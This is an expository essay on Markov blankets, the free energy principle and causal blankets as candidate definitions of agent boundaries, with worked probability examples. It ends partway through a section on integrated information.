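# Statistical boundaries as units of agency: Markov blankets, causal blankets and what goals are about

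## The question, and the probability theory it needs

A statistical boundary is a set of variables between the inside of a system and everything outside it. Each side affects the other only through these variables. The usual example is a cell's membrane, with its receptors and pumps. Several theories in agent foundations, the field that tries to define agents mathematically, start from such boundaries and hold that an agent is at least a part of the world that has one. Their main tool, the Markov blanket, comes from statistics, where people used it to shorten calculations.

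Suppose we have a complete description of a world, consisting of the state of every small region at every moment and the laws that lead from one moment to the next. Nothing in it is labelled "animal" or "person". Which parts are agents? Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, explains that the laws don't help answer this, because they are the same in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that doesn't. The two volumes still differ in other ways, such as how dangerous they are.

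The puzzle arises even in very simple worlds. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, and one fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and the states of its eight neighbours. Some starting patterns produce a "glider", a cluster of five "on" cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Viewers spot it at once, but the rule refers only to cells and neighbours, so a further definition is needed to say what a glider is in those terms. Biehl reviewed the proposed definitions for worlds like this, where the next state depends only on the present one, possibly with some randomness, and concluded that there was no accepted formal way to identify things like gliders.

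"Which parts are agents?" also hides three questions that writers often run together:

- Where does an agent end? This asks for the line between the agent and the rest of the world.
- Which bounded things have goals? Soap bubbles hold together as distinct things, and Biehl does not count them as agents. In *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* the example is a rock, whose edge is clearer than that of most animals.
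- What are the goals about? A thirsty person who drinks may be after the water, the end of a dry throat, or a body with enough fluid in it. These can come apart, since a drug might cure the dryness and leave the body parched.

An answer to one of these questions need not answer the others. Biehl's thesis defines entities, actions and perceptions but not goals. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) write that a Markov blanket indicates a possible way to split a system into two interacting parts "and nothing else". This is striking because they work in the tradition of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which has treated blankets as much more significant.

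### Variables, information and graphs

A random variable is a quantity, such as the result of a coin toss or the air temperature at noon tomorrow, with a probability attached to each value it might take. It need not belong to a fixed place. The temperature of a cat's skin is a random variable even as the cat moves around.

Two variables X and Y are *conditionally independent* given a third variable Z when

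P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z)

for all values x and y and every z that can occur. In words: for somebody who already knows Z, learning Y changes nothing about X. Take two cheap thermometers outside the same window. Their readings rise and fall together. But if their errors are unrelated, then for somebody who knows the true air temperature one reading has no bearing on the other. The air temperature *screens off* the readings from each other.

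*Mutual information* puts a number on how much two variables tell about each other:

MI(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the unit is the bit. For example, a fair coin flip and an accurate photograph of the result have one bit of mutual information, while flips of two separate coins have none. *Conditional mutual information*, MI(X; Y | Z), is calculated the same way for each value of Z, using the probabilities given that value, and then averaged over Z. The two thermometers have high mutual information, but zero conditional mutual information given the air temperature. Conditional mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z (Liu and Liu, 2018, *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*). If Z is supposed to be a boundary between X and Y, a positive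 value therefore measures the leak, meaning how much X and Y still tell us about each other once Z is known.

A *causal graph* shows variables as nodes and direct causal influences as arrows, and no route along the arrows ever leads back to its start. Pearl, in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, gives the temperature of a device and the gender of a patient as examples of nodes. The graph for the thermometers has one arrow from the air temperature to each reading. Some nodes may be *latent variables*, quantities that an observer infers and does not observe. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, offer the ripeness of a watermelon, which a shopper judges from the sound of a knock. (Natural latents, a special kind that comes up later, are latent variables recoverable from any one of several parts of the world.)

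Three nodes in a row can have their arrows arranged in three ways, and the whole subject turns on the difference between them:

- In a chain, X → Z → Y, influence runs through the middle. X and Y are normally dependent, and knowing Z screens them off.
- With a common cause, X ← Z → Y, the same holds. The thermometers are a case.
- With a common effect, X → Z ← Y, everything is the other way round. X and Y are independent to begin with, and learning Z (or anything downstream of Z) can make them dependent. Statisticians call Z a *collider*.

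A set of known variables blocks a path, however long, if it contains the middle node of a chain or common cause on the path, or if the path passes through a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, give the theorem that if a set blocks every path between two groups of nodes, it screens them off from each other in every probability distribution that fits the graph. The converse fails for some distributions, which contain independencies that the arrows do not show.

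### Pearl's Markov blanket

Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. A Markov blanket is defined for a target, which is one or more variables chosen from a larger collection. The blanket is a set of other variables in the collection such that, given their values, the target is independent of all the remaining variables. Someone who knows the values of the blanket variables can therefore ignore the remaining ones when predicting the target.

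In a directed graph, the blanket of a node consists of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), its children (the nodes its own arrows lead to) and the children's other parents. Pearl and colleagues use a five-node graph whose nodes can stand for the season, whether a sprinkler ran, whether it rained, whether the pavement is wet and whether it is slippery. Arrows lead from the season to the sprinkler and the rain, from both of those to the wet pavement, and from the wet pavement to slipperiness. The sprinkler's blanket is then the season, the wet pavement and the rain. The rain has no influence on the sprinkler, but it belongs in the blanket because the pavement is a collider, and wet pavement is good evidence that the sprinkler ran on a dry day but little evidence of it after a storm. Slipperiness is outside the blanket because it adds nothing for anyone who knows whether the pavement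 is wet.

The recipe starts from a chosen target. Bruineberg and colleagues work through a network of twenty nodes in which one node has a blanket of six: two parents, two children and two other parents of those children. Choosing a neighbouring node as the target gives a different blanket. Since every node in a graph has a blanket, we need a criterion beyond the definition to pick out which of the very many blankets matter if they are to mark off agents.

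All the variables other than the target form a blanket of it, and adding variables to any blanket gives another blanket. The interesting case is a *minimal* blanket, one that stops being a blanket if any variable is removed. Liu and Liu, like many statisticians, call this a Markov boundary. The recipe always yields a blanket but, as Pearl and colleagues warn, not always a minimal one. A target can also have more than one minimal blanket. For example, if two gauges always show the same value, and the target depends on that value, a minimal blanket needs only one of them, and it can be either. Liu and Liu prove that whenever there is more than one minimal blanket, redundancy of this general type is the reason. If every combination of values has positive probability, the minimal blanket is unique.

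Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Bruineberg and colleagues define the Markov blanket as the minimal set, and Beck and Ramstead say in a footnote that they use "blanket" and "boundary" interchangeably. From here on, a Markov blanket is any set that screens off, minimal or not.

### Two borders with three coins

Let I be a variable inside some system, E a variable outside it, and B a border between them. Suppose no arrow runs directly between I and E. Whether B screens I off from E then depends on which way the other arrows point, so the lack of a direct arrow is not enough to guarantee it.

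Start with a chain, I → B → E. I is a fair coin. B copies I but gets it wrong 10% of the time, and E copies B with the same error rate. E matches I if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So the two ways of matching have probability 0.41 each and the two ways of differing 0.09 each, where independent coins would give 0.25 to all four. Putting these into the formula gives

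MI(I; E) = 0.82 log₂(0.41 / 0.25) + 0.18 log₂(0.09 / 0.25) ≈ 0.32 bits.

A single copying step preserves about 0.53 bits, and the second step loses some of what survived the first. Suppose B shows heads. Then I and E are each heads with probability 0.9, and both are heads with probability 0.81, the product of the two. The probabilities also multiply for the other combinations of I and E, and when B shows tails. So MI(I; E | B) = 0, meaning that the inside and the outside share information only through the border, and B is a Markov blanket of I.

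Reversing one arrow gives I → B ← E. Suppose I and E are independent fair coins, so MI(I; E) = 0, and B records whether they differ. An observer who knows from B that the coins differ, and then sees that I is heads, knows that E is tails. Given B, each coin determines the other, so MI(I; E | B) = 1 bit, the maximum for two coins. Even if B is wrong 10% of the time, conditioning on it still creates about 0.53 bits of dependence.

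So although B sits between I and E in the graph and no arrow bypasses it, B is not a Markov blanket of I. I has one child, B, whose other parent is E, so Pearl's recipe correctly gives B and E together as the blanket of I. The border then includes the outside, and nothing is left for it to screen off from I.

The same problem can arise at real borders, as well as with coins, because a border is often a common effect of what lies on either side. Pressure inside a balloon pushes the rubber out and pressure outside pushes it in, so somebody who knows how far the rubber has stretched can work out one pressure from the other. It therefore doesn't follow that a membrane is a Markov blanket just because the inside and the outside touch only through it. A theory needs further assumptions to reach that conclusion.

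### Inside, outside and the two halves of a border

Theories of agency require a border to have inputs and outputs, as well as to screen off the inside from the outside. Most of them therefore divide the world into four parts: *internal states*, *external states*, and a border made of *sensory states* (its inputs) and *active states* (its outputs). The parts differ in which others they can directly influence and which can directly influence them. *Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) writes out the pattern that Friston and others use, and a bacterium swimming toward sugar can illustrate it.

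| Part | In the bacterium | Can depend directly on |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | the chemistry inside the cell | internal, sensory and active states |
| Active states | the motors that turn its tails | internal, sensory and active states |
| Sensory states | the receptors on its surface | external, sensory and active states |
| External states | the sugar in the water | external, sensory and active states |

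Four arrows are missing: the two between internal and external states, the one from external to active states, and the one from internal to sensory states. The remaining arrows allow a circle. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes how sensory states depend on external states, external states on active states, and active states on internal states. Internal states depend in turn on sensory states, which completes the *perception-action loop*. A causal graph cannot contain a loop, so theorists give each variable a separate node for every moment and let the arrows run forward in time.

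The division into sensory and active states fits Pearl's recipe only roughly. A single internal node's parents look like sensory states and its children look like active ones, but the children's other parents don't clearly belong to either group. Bruineberg and colleagues found no agreement on how to classify them. Friston's original rule would classify them, because it makes a border state sensory if it is a child of external states and active otherwise, but several later papers describe only parents and children.

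A more important limit for what follows is that the blanket condition treats the two sides alike. Swapping "internal" with "external" and "sensory" with "active" throughout the table leaves it unchanged. Rosas and colleagues object that, because of this symmetry, the condition can't be used to tell which way the loop runs. For a bacterium in a pond, the condition doesn't identify which is the agent and which is the environment. Beck and Ramstead accept the symmetry and conclude that a blanket's statistics describe the "policy" of the surroundings, meaning how they respond to what the object does, as fully as they describe the object's policy.

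Theorists have used these ideas in very different ways. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, argues that the internal states of anything with a Markov blanket will appear to model the outside world and act on it. Rosas and colleagues replace the blanket with the information in each side's past that helps predict the other side's next step. Andrew Critch allows the boundary to leak, measures the leaks, and requires the inside and the boundary together to make decisions that preserve the boundary. Biehl looks for patterns spread over space and time in which every part makes the other parts more probable. *A Matter of Time* (2026) grounds agency in how a living system maintains its own organisation, and treats blankets as a redescription of that. Bruineberg and colleagues hold that Pearl's blankets belong to a scientist's model, and that treating them as boundaries in the world requires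 extra metaphysical premises. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that no fixed set of nodes can enclose an agent whose path depends on what it meets. Demski no longer endorses the argument.

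## The free energy principle: a thing is whatever has a Markov blanket

Friston's free energy principle starts from the fact that anything that lasts must stay distinguishable from its surroundings. A drop of ink in a glass of water spreads until no drop is left, while a living cell in the same water keeps its inside different from its outside. Many biological theories address what things must do to exist. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) instead ask, "if things exist, what must they do?"

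Friston had already reversed the argument in 2013. Earlier versions held that living systems must keep a quantity called free energy low, because otherwise they would disperse. Friston found this somewhat tautological and claimed instead that any system that exists will *appear* to keep its free energy low, and so will appear to infer what is going on around it.

A claim about what things must do requires a definition of a thing. Friston and colleagues describe the world only by probabilities, so they have to define the boundary between a thing and everything else in terms of probabilities. Conditional independence suits this purpose because it lets inside and outside affect each other, but only through a blanket. Complete independence would be too strong, since it would describe two unrelated systems. In 2013, Friston used this standard to count a cell's surface as a possible blanket, but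 not a candle flame's, because gas streaming from the flame destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost instantly.

### What the argument assumes

A body that keeps its temperature near 37 °C can serve as an example. Let the "thing" be the part of the nervous system that regulates temperature. Its four kinds of state are then:

- External states (η): the temperature of the body's tissues and of the room.
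- Sensory states (s): the signals of the temperature receptors.
- Active states (a): the muscles that shiver.
- Internal states (μ): the activity of the brain cells that do the regulating.

This is simplified, since a cold body also cools those brain cells directly.

The theory assumes that the four change according to these equations:

dη/dt = f_η(η, s, a) + noise

ds/dt = f_s(η, s, a) + noise

da/dt = f_a(s, a, μ) + noise

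dμ/dt = f_μ(s, a, μ) + noise

The left side of each line is a rate of change, f is the average push on that state, and the noise is random fluctuation. Internal states do not appear in the first two lines, and external states do not appear in the last two, so neither directly affects the other. The same arrows are missing from the table for the bacterium. The four sources of noise must also be independent, because noise that affected internal and external states at once would link them without passing through the blanket.

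The theory also assumes a *steady state*, in which the probability of finding the system in any particular condition no longer changes. A body's temperature, for example, still varies, but the range and frequency of the variations stay the same. Friston and colleagues need this assumption because they define a thing by these probabilities, and if the probabilities kept changing, the thing might exist only for an instant. The steady state is "non-equilibrium" because a body has to keep burning food to stay warm. In anything that grows and dies, it can hold only for a limited period. A later version of the theory, in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), avoids the assumption by using the probabilities of the system's whole histories.

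Finally, internal and external states must be independent at steady state given the blanket:

p(η, μ | s, a) = p(η | s, a) p(μ | s, a)

The equations alone don't guarantee a Markov blanket. Friston and colleagues derive one from them, but only with extra restrictions on how the states circulate. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) work out when missing influences produce a blanket in Gaussian (bell-shaped) steady states and when they don't. It is therefore safer to list the blanket as a separate assumption, as de Vries (2026) does in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*.

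### What follows from the assumptions

Noise spreads things out. If nothing opposed it, the body's temperature would wander further and further from 37 °C. For the probabilities to stay constant, the average push on the system has to undo the spreading. Leaving out a correction term, the push must have the form

f(x) = (Γ + Q) ∇ log p(x)

where x stands for all four kinds of state together and ∇ log p(x) points in the direction in which log-probability rises fastest. Γ measures the strength of the noise, and its part of the push leads toward more probable states. Q produces a circulation among equally probable states, which leaves the probabilities as they are. Friston compares the result to walking up a winding mountain path.

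This standard result has a consequence that Friston found curious. The brain cells climb a landscape of probabilities in which the body's temperature is one of the dimensions, even though their equation does not contain that temperature. They can do this because the push on them reflects an average over all possible body temperatures, weighted by how probable each one is given s, a and μ. The internal and active states therefore climb log p(s, a, μ), which depends only on the thing's own states.

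The negative of this logarithm is the *surprisal*, which is high for improbable states. So internal and active states tend to move toward lower surprisal. De Vries calls this the core mathematical result of the principle, though it doesn't yet involve beliefs.

Each state of the blanket has an expected internal state and an expected external state. In *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) ask when the expected external state can be worked out from the expected internal one. Suppose muscle activity stays constant. When the receptors signal that the body is half a degree too cold, it is on average 0.4 degrees too cold, because part of the signal is error, and the regulating cells fire on average 5 spikes per second faster than usual. Both averages double when the signal doubles, so multiplying the expected extra spikes per second by 0.08 gives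 the expected shortfall in degrees. Da Costa and colleagues call such a rule a *synchronisation map*.

The map from expected internal states to expected external states does not exist if two blanket states share the same expected internal state but have different expected external states. If the links between the inside and the blanket are random, this almost never happens when the inside has at least as many dimensions as the blanket. Friston and colleagues require both the internal and the active states to outnumber the sensory states, and they conclude that the principle applies to large things with a lot of internal activity.

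### Reading the inside as beliefs

The theory then interprets each internal state as encoding a belief, which is a probability distribution over external states, written q_μ(η). In the example, 5 extra spikes per second would encode a bell curve centred at 0.4 degrees too cold. De Vries says plainly that the dynamics do not require this interpretation.

*On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022) uses "belief" to mean only a probability distribution, so a brain cell with beliefs in this sense need not hold anything true or false in the way a person does. "Model" also has a minimal meaning. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Clark (2017) remarks that a boat is, in this technical sense, a model of the sea. Friston and colleagues accept that one could also swap the labels and describe the outside as tracking the inside.

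Given a belief, we can define the *variational free energy*:

F(s, a, μ) = D[ q_μ(η) ‖ p(η | s, a) ] − log p(s, a, μ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. Here it compares the belief with the distribution that a perfect reasoner who knew the blanket's state would assign to the external states. The other term is the surprisal. Because D is never negative, F is never less than the surprisal. The name "free energy" is an analogy with physics, and *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) warns that F is not a physical free energy.

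Suppose the receptors again signal half a degree too cold, and that the correct distribution is a bell curve with its centre at 0.4 degrees too cold and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the cells fire at their expected 5 extra spikes per second, the belief is exactly right and D = 0. If they fire at 10, the belief has its centre at 0.8 degrees, and

D = (0.8 − 0.4)² / (2 × 0.2²) = 2

in natural-logarithm units. A rate of 10 is also less usual for this signal. If the standard deviation of the rate is 5, this adds 0.5 to the surprisal, so F is higher by 2.5 in total. Da Costa and colleagues prove the general fact for Gaussian steady states: for any state of the blanket, the expected internal state is the one with the lowest free energy.

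We can also split the same quantity up differently:

F = D[ q_μ(η) ‖ p(η) ] − E_q[ log p(s, a, μ | η) ]

The first term, *complexity*, measures how far the belief departs from what was probable before any signal arrived. The second term, *accuracy*, is subtracted from it and measures how well the belief predicts the thing's own states (E_q is an average over the belief). A low free energy therefore means that the belief fits the evidence without departing further than necessary from what was probable beforehand. Statisticians minimise this quantity when exact inference would take too long, so it seems natural to describe a system that minimises it as inferring.

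It is unclear how much this description adds, because in their 2022 restatement Friston and colleagues *define* the belief as the correct distribution. D is then always zero, free energy equals surprisal, and "minimising free energy" just means moving toward probable states. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) admits that such a definition could be read as a mathematical "sleight of hand". Friston and colleagues ask whether the talk of inference adds anything, and answer that the most probable paths of the internal and active states match those of a Bayesian filter, an engineer's method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The version from Da Costa and colleagues is stronger on this point because it allows a belief to be wrong, as it is at 10 spikes per second.

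### Action

An organism can warm itself through its active states, which influence the outside, but not through correct beliefs about the cold alone. For a Gaussian steady state, Da Costa and colleagues show that, given the sensory states, the expected active and internal states together have the lowest free energy. For example, a signal of cold goes with a certain amount of shivering, which warms the tissues and brings the signal back toward its usual value. Average surprisal is entropy, a measure of spread, so a system that keeps its average surprisal low also keeps its states from dispersing. Da Costa and colleagues compare this with the controllers engineers use to hold a machine near a set point. They also read the steady state as the agent's goal, which is a further interpretation.

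The action with the lowest free energy is the one most typical of that system in that situation. Shivering counts as the right response to cold because the assumed steady state is one in which the body shivers when it is cold. So the principle describes what a body that stays warm must look like statistically, but it doesn't explain why some bodies stay warm and others freeze.

Friston and colleagues accept that the free energy principle is almost tautological and can't be falsified as mathematics, but they say a specific model of a specific creature can be. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball but lets a physicist calculate the path of a particular ball. Ramstead and colleagues add that the free energy principle starts from a stipulated definition of a thing and makes no claim about what things "really are", which bears on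 the charge that it confuses model and world.

### A simulated soup

In 2013 Friston also looked for these effects in a simulation. It contained 128 subsystems that influenced one another at short range, each with a position and some electrochemical states. Friston took the eight most interconnected subsystems as the inside and used Pearl's recipe to find their blanket, which left 82 outside. Finding a blanket was not a discovery, because the recipe yields one for any choice of eight subsystems.

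The more informative result is that activity inside the blanket predicted the movements of some external subsystems, although nothing linked them directly. For five of the 82, the prediction was better than the best one Friston got after reversing the external movements in time, which destroys any real connection. Friston gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052, but that is the binomial probability of *more* than five. The probability of five or more is about 0.003. Both figures treat the 82 subsystems as independent, though they influence one another's movements, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

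Friston then stopped the active, the sensory or the internal subsystems from influencing their neighbours electrochemically. The cluster fell apart in each case, but kept its shape for the 512 seconds of the test when left alone. Friston takes this as a sign that the cluster maintains itself. A plainer explanation is that the simulation's rules make subsystems attract each other only when their electrochemical states agree, so anything that stops them from synchronising also removes the attraction.

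### Blankets within blankets

Friston's definition applies at every scale. An animal has a blanket, and inside it are the blankets of its organs, their cells and the cells' nuclei, each nested in the one before. De Vries describes how such nesting could work for two agents that sense and affect both each other and the world around them. The sensory and active states that face outward form the blanket of the pair. Those that face the other agent become internal to the pair, along with both agents' internal states. De Vries applies this to a team of football-playing robots. The nesting holds only under certain conditions on how the agents connect and how coarsely we describe them.

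In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, the parts construct the larger blanket, as when undifferentiated cells arrange themselves into a body with a particular form. On this account, blankets don't have to coincide with physical surfaces.

Friston asked whether lifelike behaviour must be everywhere if every blanket brings inference with it. He conjectured that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, meaning the ones that change least. A petrified stone also has low entropy, so he added that living things move through many different states while repeatedly returning to a limited number of them.

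### Where the mind ends

The warmth of the body's tissues was an external state in the temperature example, but it is an internal state if we take the whole animal as the thing. The definition allows both blankets to exist at once, and philosophers disagree about what this means for the boundary of the mind.

The disagreement grew out of the "extended mind" argument that Clark and David Chalmers made in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man who relies on a notebook in place of his memory, and argued that what is written in it can count among his beliefs. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses Markov blankets to argue against this. He places the mind's blanket where the sensory receptors deliver their input and where commands for movement leave, mainly in the spinal cord. Once we know the states of this blanket, knowing what lies beyond it does not improve our predictions of what the mind will do. The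 notebook and the rest of the body are therefore outside the mind. Such a mind could not tell apart two worlds that produced the same sensory input.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, use the same mathematics to reach the opposite conclusion. They agree that perception and action form the mind's boundary, and propose using Markov blankets to locate it. They argue that because blankets nest, the mind's boundaries do too, and that some of these boundaries include objects in the environment. This is also their reply to Chalmers, who had come to see perception and action as interfaces that separate a mind from its surroundings, and who thought this was the most serious challenge to the extended mind.

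Hohwy objects that a notebook would have to be outside one boundary, since the mind represents it, and inside another, since it is part of the mind. That would give two overlapping agents. Clark sees no problem in this. When a blind person uses a cane, evidence about the street arrives through the cane, but if the person loses it, the cane becomes another object to search for. On Hohwy's account, the brain reduces prediction errors, and Hohwy also doubts that a notebook does anything to reduce them. Clark replies that an inert part can still help the whole, as when the stones some birds swallow help keep them alive by grinding up their food.

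Clark is right about overlap. Hohwy can claim that there is a blanket at the edge of the nervous system, if conditional independence holds there, but not that it is the only one. To single it out, Hohwy needs a further premise about what minds do.

But Clark's argument is also a problem for Kirchhoff and Kiverstein. Clark cites an experiment in which Botox injections that stiffened people's faces slowed their reading of emotional sentences. The question is whether the movement of the face is part of the thinking or only an input to it. Clark says that asking whether the face lies inside the mind's blanket doesn't help, because there are many blankets and we would still need to know which of them is the mind's. Clark thinks the choice depends on what we are trying to explain. If so, the mathematics can show that a boundary around a person and a notebook is possible, but not that it is the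 boundary of the mind.

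## Causal blankets: boundaries built from what predicts the future

Under Friston's definition, the present state of a border's receptors and motors has to screen off the inside from the outside. Rosas and colleagues object to this for two reasons. First, the symmetry described earlier makes it impossible to tell a border's inputs from its outputs. Second, because of memory, the inside may hold information about the outside that is no longer present in the border. The blanket condition then fails, even if all of that information came in through the border.

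Their alternative, the *causal blanket*, is a boundary made of the information in each side's past that helps predict the other side's next step.

### A memory that the border no longer shows

Suppose a fair coin lies outside and nobody ever turns it over. The sensor showed the coin once, and the inside stored the result. Since then the sensor has shown only random noise. (To keep things simple, the system has no motors.) For somebody who knows the sensor's present state, the coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails. So is the stored record, but the two always match. Therefore

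MI(inside; outside | border) = 1 bit,

and for a Markov blanket it would have to be zero. A positive value normally indicates a leak, but nothing has leaked here, because no influence ever bypassed the sensor. The shared bit came in through the sensor, which has since lost it.

In *Memory and Markov Blankets*, Parr, Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) defend the free energy principle against this objection. They point out that the blanket condition applies to the steady state, in which the system's statistics no longer depend on how it started. An observation gives the system a new starting point. Until the effects wear off, the inside and the outside can share information that the border lacks. Parr and colleagues identify memory with this temporary departure from the blanket condition.

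They simulated a system with one internal, one external and one blanket variable, whose steady state has a Markov blanket. They started the blanket variable almost exactly at its expected value, as if somebody had just observed it. The internal and external variables then became dependent given the present value of the blanket variable. This dependence rose and fell several times before fading, and faded faster when the random fluctuations were stronger. They add that in a living creature, some of these departures from conditional independence might last for many years.

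So a system can have both a memory and a Markov blanket at steady state. But Parr and colleagues assume that the steady state has a blanket, and a system with a memory need not have one there. Their argument doesn't cover the permanent coin, because the system keeps its value forever, but a small change to the example makes the argument apply. At each step, a fresh toss replaces the coin's value with probability 0.1. The sensor shows the coin half the time, at random, and is otherwise blank. The inside stores the last value shown.

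This system settles into a steady state that doesn't depend on its starting point. But whenever the sensor is blank, the stored value matches the coin with probability 10/11, so the two share about 0.56 bits of information that the sensor lacks. When the sensor shows the coin, the stored value adds no information about it. The conditional mutual information therefore averages about 0.28 bits and stays there forever.

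Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that there is rarely a reason to assume that inside and outside are independent given the present state of the sensors and motors, and often a reason to assume they are not. Under mild assumptions, however, they are independent given the whole *history* of the sensors and motors. Two strangers who have only ever spoken by telephone may know a lot about each other, but someone with a recording of every call would learn nothing new about one of them by learning more about the other. In the coin example, the sensor's history includes the moment when it showed the coin, so conditioning on that history reduces the shared information to zero.

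*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) similarly defines the Markov blanket as a process that screens off the internal process from the external one over a period of time. It also interprets internal states as encoding beliefs about external ones.

But a complete history is a cumbersome boundary, because it keeps growing and most of what it contains no longer helps predict the future. Rosas and colleagues had already proposed a way to keep only the part that does.

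### Grouping pasts by what they predict

The method comes from computational mechanics, which studies how much of a process's past bears on its future. Its basic concept is the *causal state*. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield put two pasts in the same causal state exactly when both pasts give the same probabilities for every possible future.

Suppose a lamp is always dark in the step after a flash, and flashes with probability 1/2 after a dark step. The lamp has infinitely many possible pasts, but they fall into only two causal states, depending on whether the lamp flashed in the last step. Given the causal state, the past and the future are independent, and no coarser grouping of the pasts predicts the future as well.

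An agent and its environment are two processes, so we need to group the pasts of one by what they predict about the other. Biehl and Polani, who later helped create causal blankets, described this in 2017 in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, for worlds in which only the present state matters. They group the environment's states by their effect on the agent's next state, and each group is one possible perception. Grouping the agent's states by their effect on the environment gives the actions. They note that adding these perceptions and actions to the model makes the interaction explicit without changing the probabilities of anything the agent and the environment do.

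Rosas and colleagues use whole pasts, and need neither a steady state nor the assumption that only the present state matters. Write X and Y for the complete pasts of the inside and the outside up to now, and X′ and Y′ for their next states. A *dynamical sufficient statistic* of the inside with respect to the outside is a summary A that meets two conditions:

- It can be computed from the inside's past alone: A = f(X).
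- Given A and the outside's own past, the rest of the inside's past tells us nothing about the outside's next state: P(y′ | x, y) = P(y′ | a, y).

The whole past X meets both conditions trivially, so the interesting summary is the smallest one. *AI in a vat* (2025) explains that a sufficient statistic is minimal if we can compute it from every other sufficient statistic.

A reciprocal version combines two summaries. The *active part*, A, summarizes the inside's past and is sufficient for predicting the outside's next state. The *sensory part*, S, summarizes the outside's past and is sufficient for predicting the inside's next state. The causal blanket is the smallest pair that meets both conditions. Rosas and colleagues describe the two parts as the "differences that make a difference."

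This deals with the permanent coin. Just before the inside stores the coin's value, the inside's next state depends on the coin, so the coin is the sensory part. Afterwards, the inside's own past contains the value, so the coin adds nothing to a prediction of what the inside will do, and the sensory part is empty if the inside ignores the noise. The inside and the outside still share one bit, but that no longer disqualifies the boundary, because the second condition takes each side's own past as given.

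Causal blankets also partly answer the complaint about symmetry. Once we have chosen which side is the inside, we can use the order of events in time to tell which half of the blanket is input and which is output. But if we swap the labels "inside" and "outside", the sensory and active parts trade roles and the definition still holds. So the construction doesn't identify which side is the agent.

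### A two-bit agent

An agent made of two bits, P and Q, is in a room with a lamp. P works the switch. If P is 1, the lamp is on at the next step with probability 0.9, and if P is 0, with probability 0.1. P takes a new random value at each step. Q records whether the lamp was on one step ago, and it affects neither the lamp nor P.

To find the active part, we group the agent's pasts by what they predict about the lamp:

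| Latest P | Latest Q | Probability that the lamp is on next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Earlier values of P and Q make no difference to the last column, so all the agent's pasts fall into two groups, labelled by the value of P. The active part excludes the note Q because Q never affects the lamp. The sensory part is the present state of the lamp, since that becomes the next value of Q. The causal blanket is the lamp's state together with P, and Q is purely internal.

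The active part of the blanket includes only what affects the outside at the next step. If an agent has settled on a movement but the decision will reach its muscles two steps from now, the decision is not yet in the active part. It enters when it is one step away from affecting the outside. This keeps the blanket from including everything inside the agent that will ever affect the outside.

The blanket also doesn't have to be a place. If a creature moves only after feeling two touches in a row, the active part of its blanket depends on what happened over several time steps, and no single piece of its surface has to carry that information.

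### Every division has one

Rosas and colleagues prove that the causal blanket always exists and is unique apart from the names of its values. The proof uses the same grouping as the table. Two inside pasts belong to the same group if, combined with any outside past, they give the same probabilities for the outside's next state. The group's label meets both conditions, so a sufficient summary exists. Any other sufficient summary must give different values to pasts from different groups, because the difference between them would still help to predict the outside. We can therefore compute the label from any sufficient summary, which makes the label the smallest one. We could compute any two smallest summaries from each other, so they would differ only in the names of their values. The same argument works in the other direction, and the two labels together are the causal blanket.

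The argument requires that every inside past can occur with every outside past. Suppose the inside has a perfect record of one outside bit, u, and its next state will depend on another outside bit, v. The sensory part can be either v or a bit that shows whether u and v match, since that bit and the inside's record of u together determine v. Neither option can be computed from the other, so there are two smallest summaries. Slight errors in the record remove the problem because every combination of inside and outside pasts then has some probability. The same condition guaranteed a unique minimal Markov blanket.

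The existence proof requires only a world divided into two processes, with no assumptions about agents, organisms or membranes. A rock and the air around it have a causal blanket, and so do the left and right halves of a bucket of water. Two independent processes also have one, though it is empty. Having a causal blanket is therefore not evidence of agency. We also can't use the blanket to find where an agent ends, because we must draw a line between inside and outside before we can work out the blanket.

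Rosas and colleagues' remedy is to measure how well the blanket describes a given division. They use *integrated information*, which is roughly the information that a whole carries about its own future beyond what its parts carry separately. They split it into what passes through the blanket and a synergistic remainder. Integrated information has several definitions. With one of the simplest,

Φ = MI(X, Y; X′, Y′) − MI(X; X′) − MI(Y; Y′),

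the rules of probability give

Φ = MI(S; X′ | X) + MI(A; Y′ | Y) + R

where R = MI(X′; Y′ | X, Y) − MI(X′; Y′).

The first two terms are *transfer entropies*. They measure how much the sensory part helps predict the inside beyond the inside's own past, and how much the active part helps predict the outside beyond the outside's own past. The remainder, R, is large when the next states of the two sides depend on each other in a way we can see only when we know both pasts.

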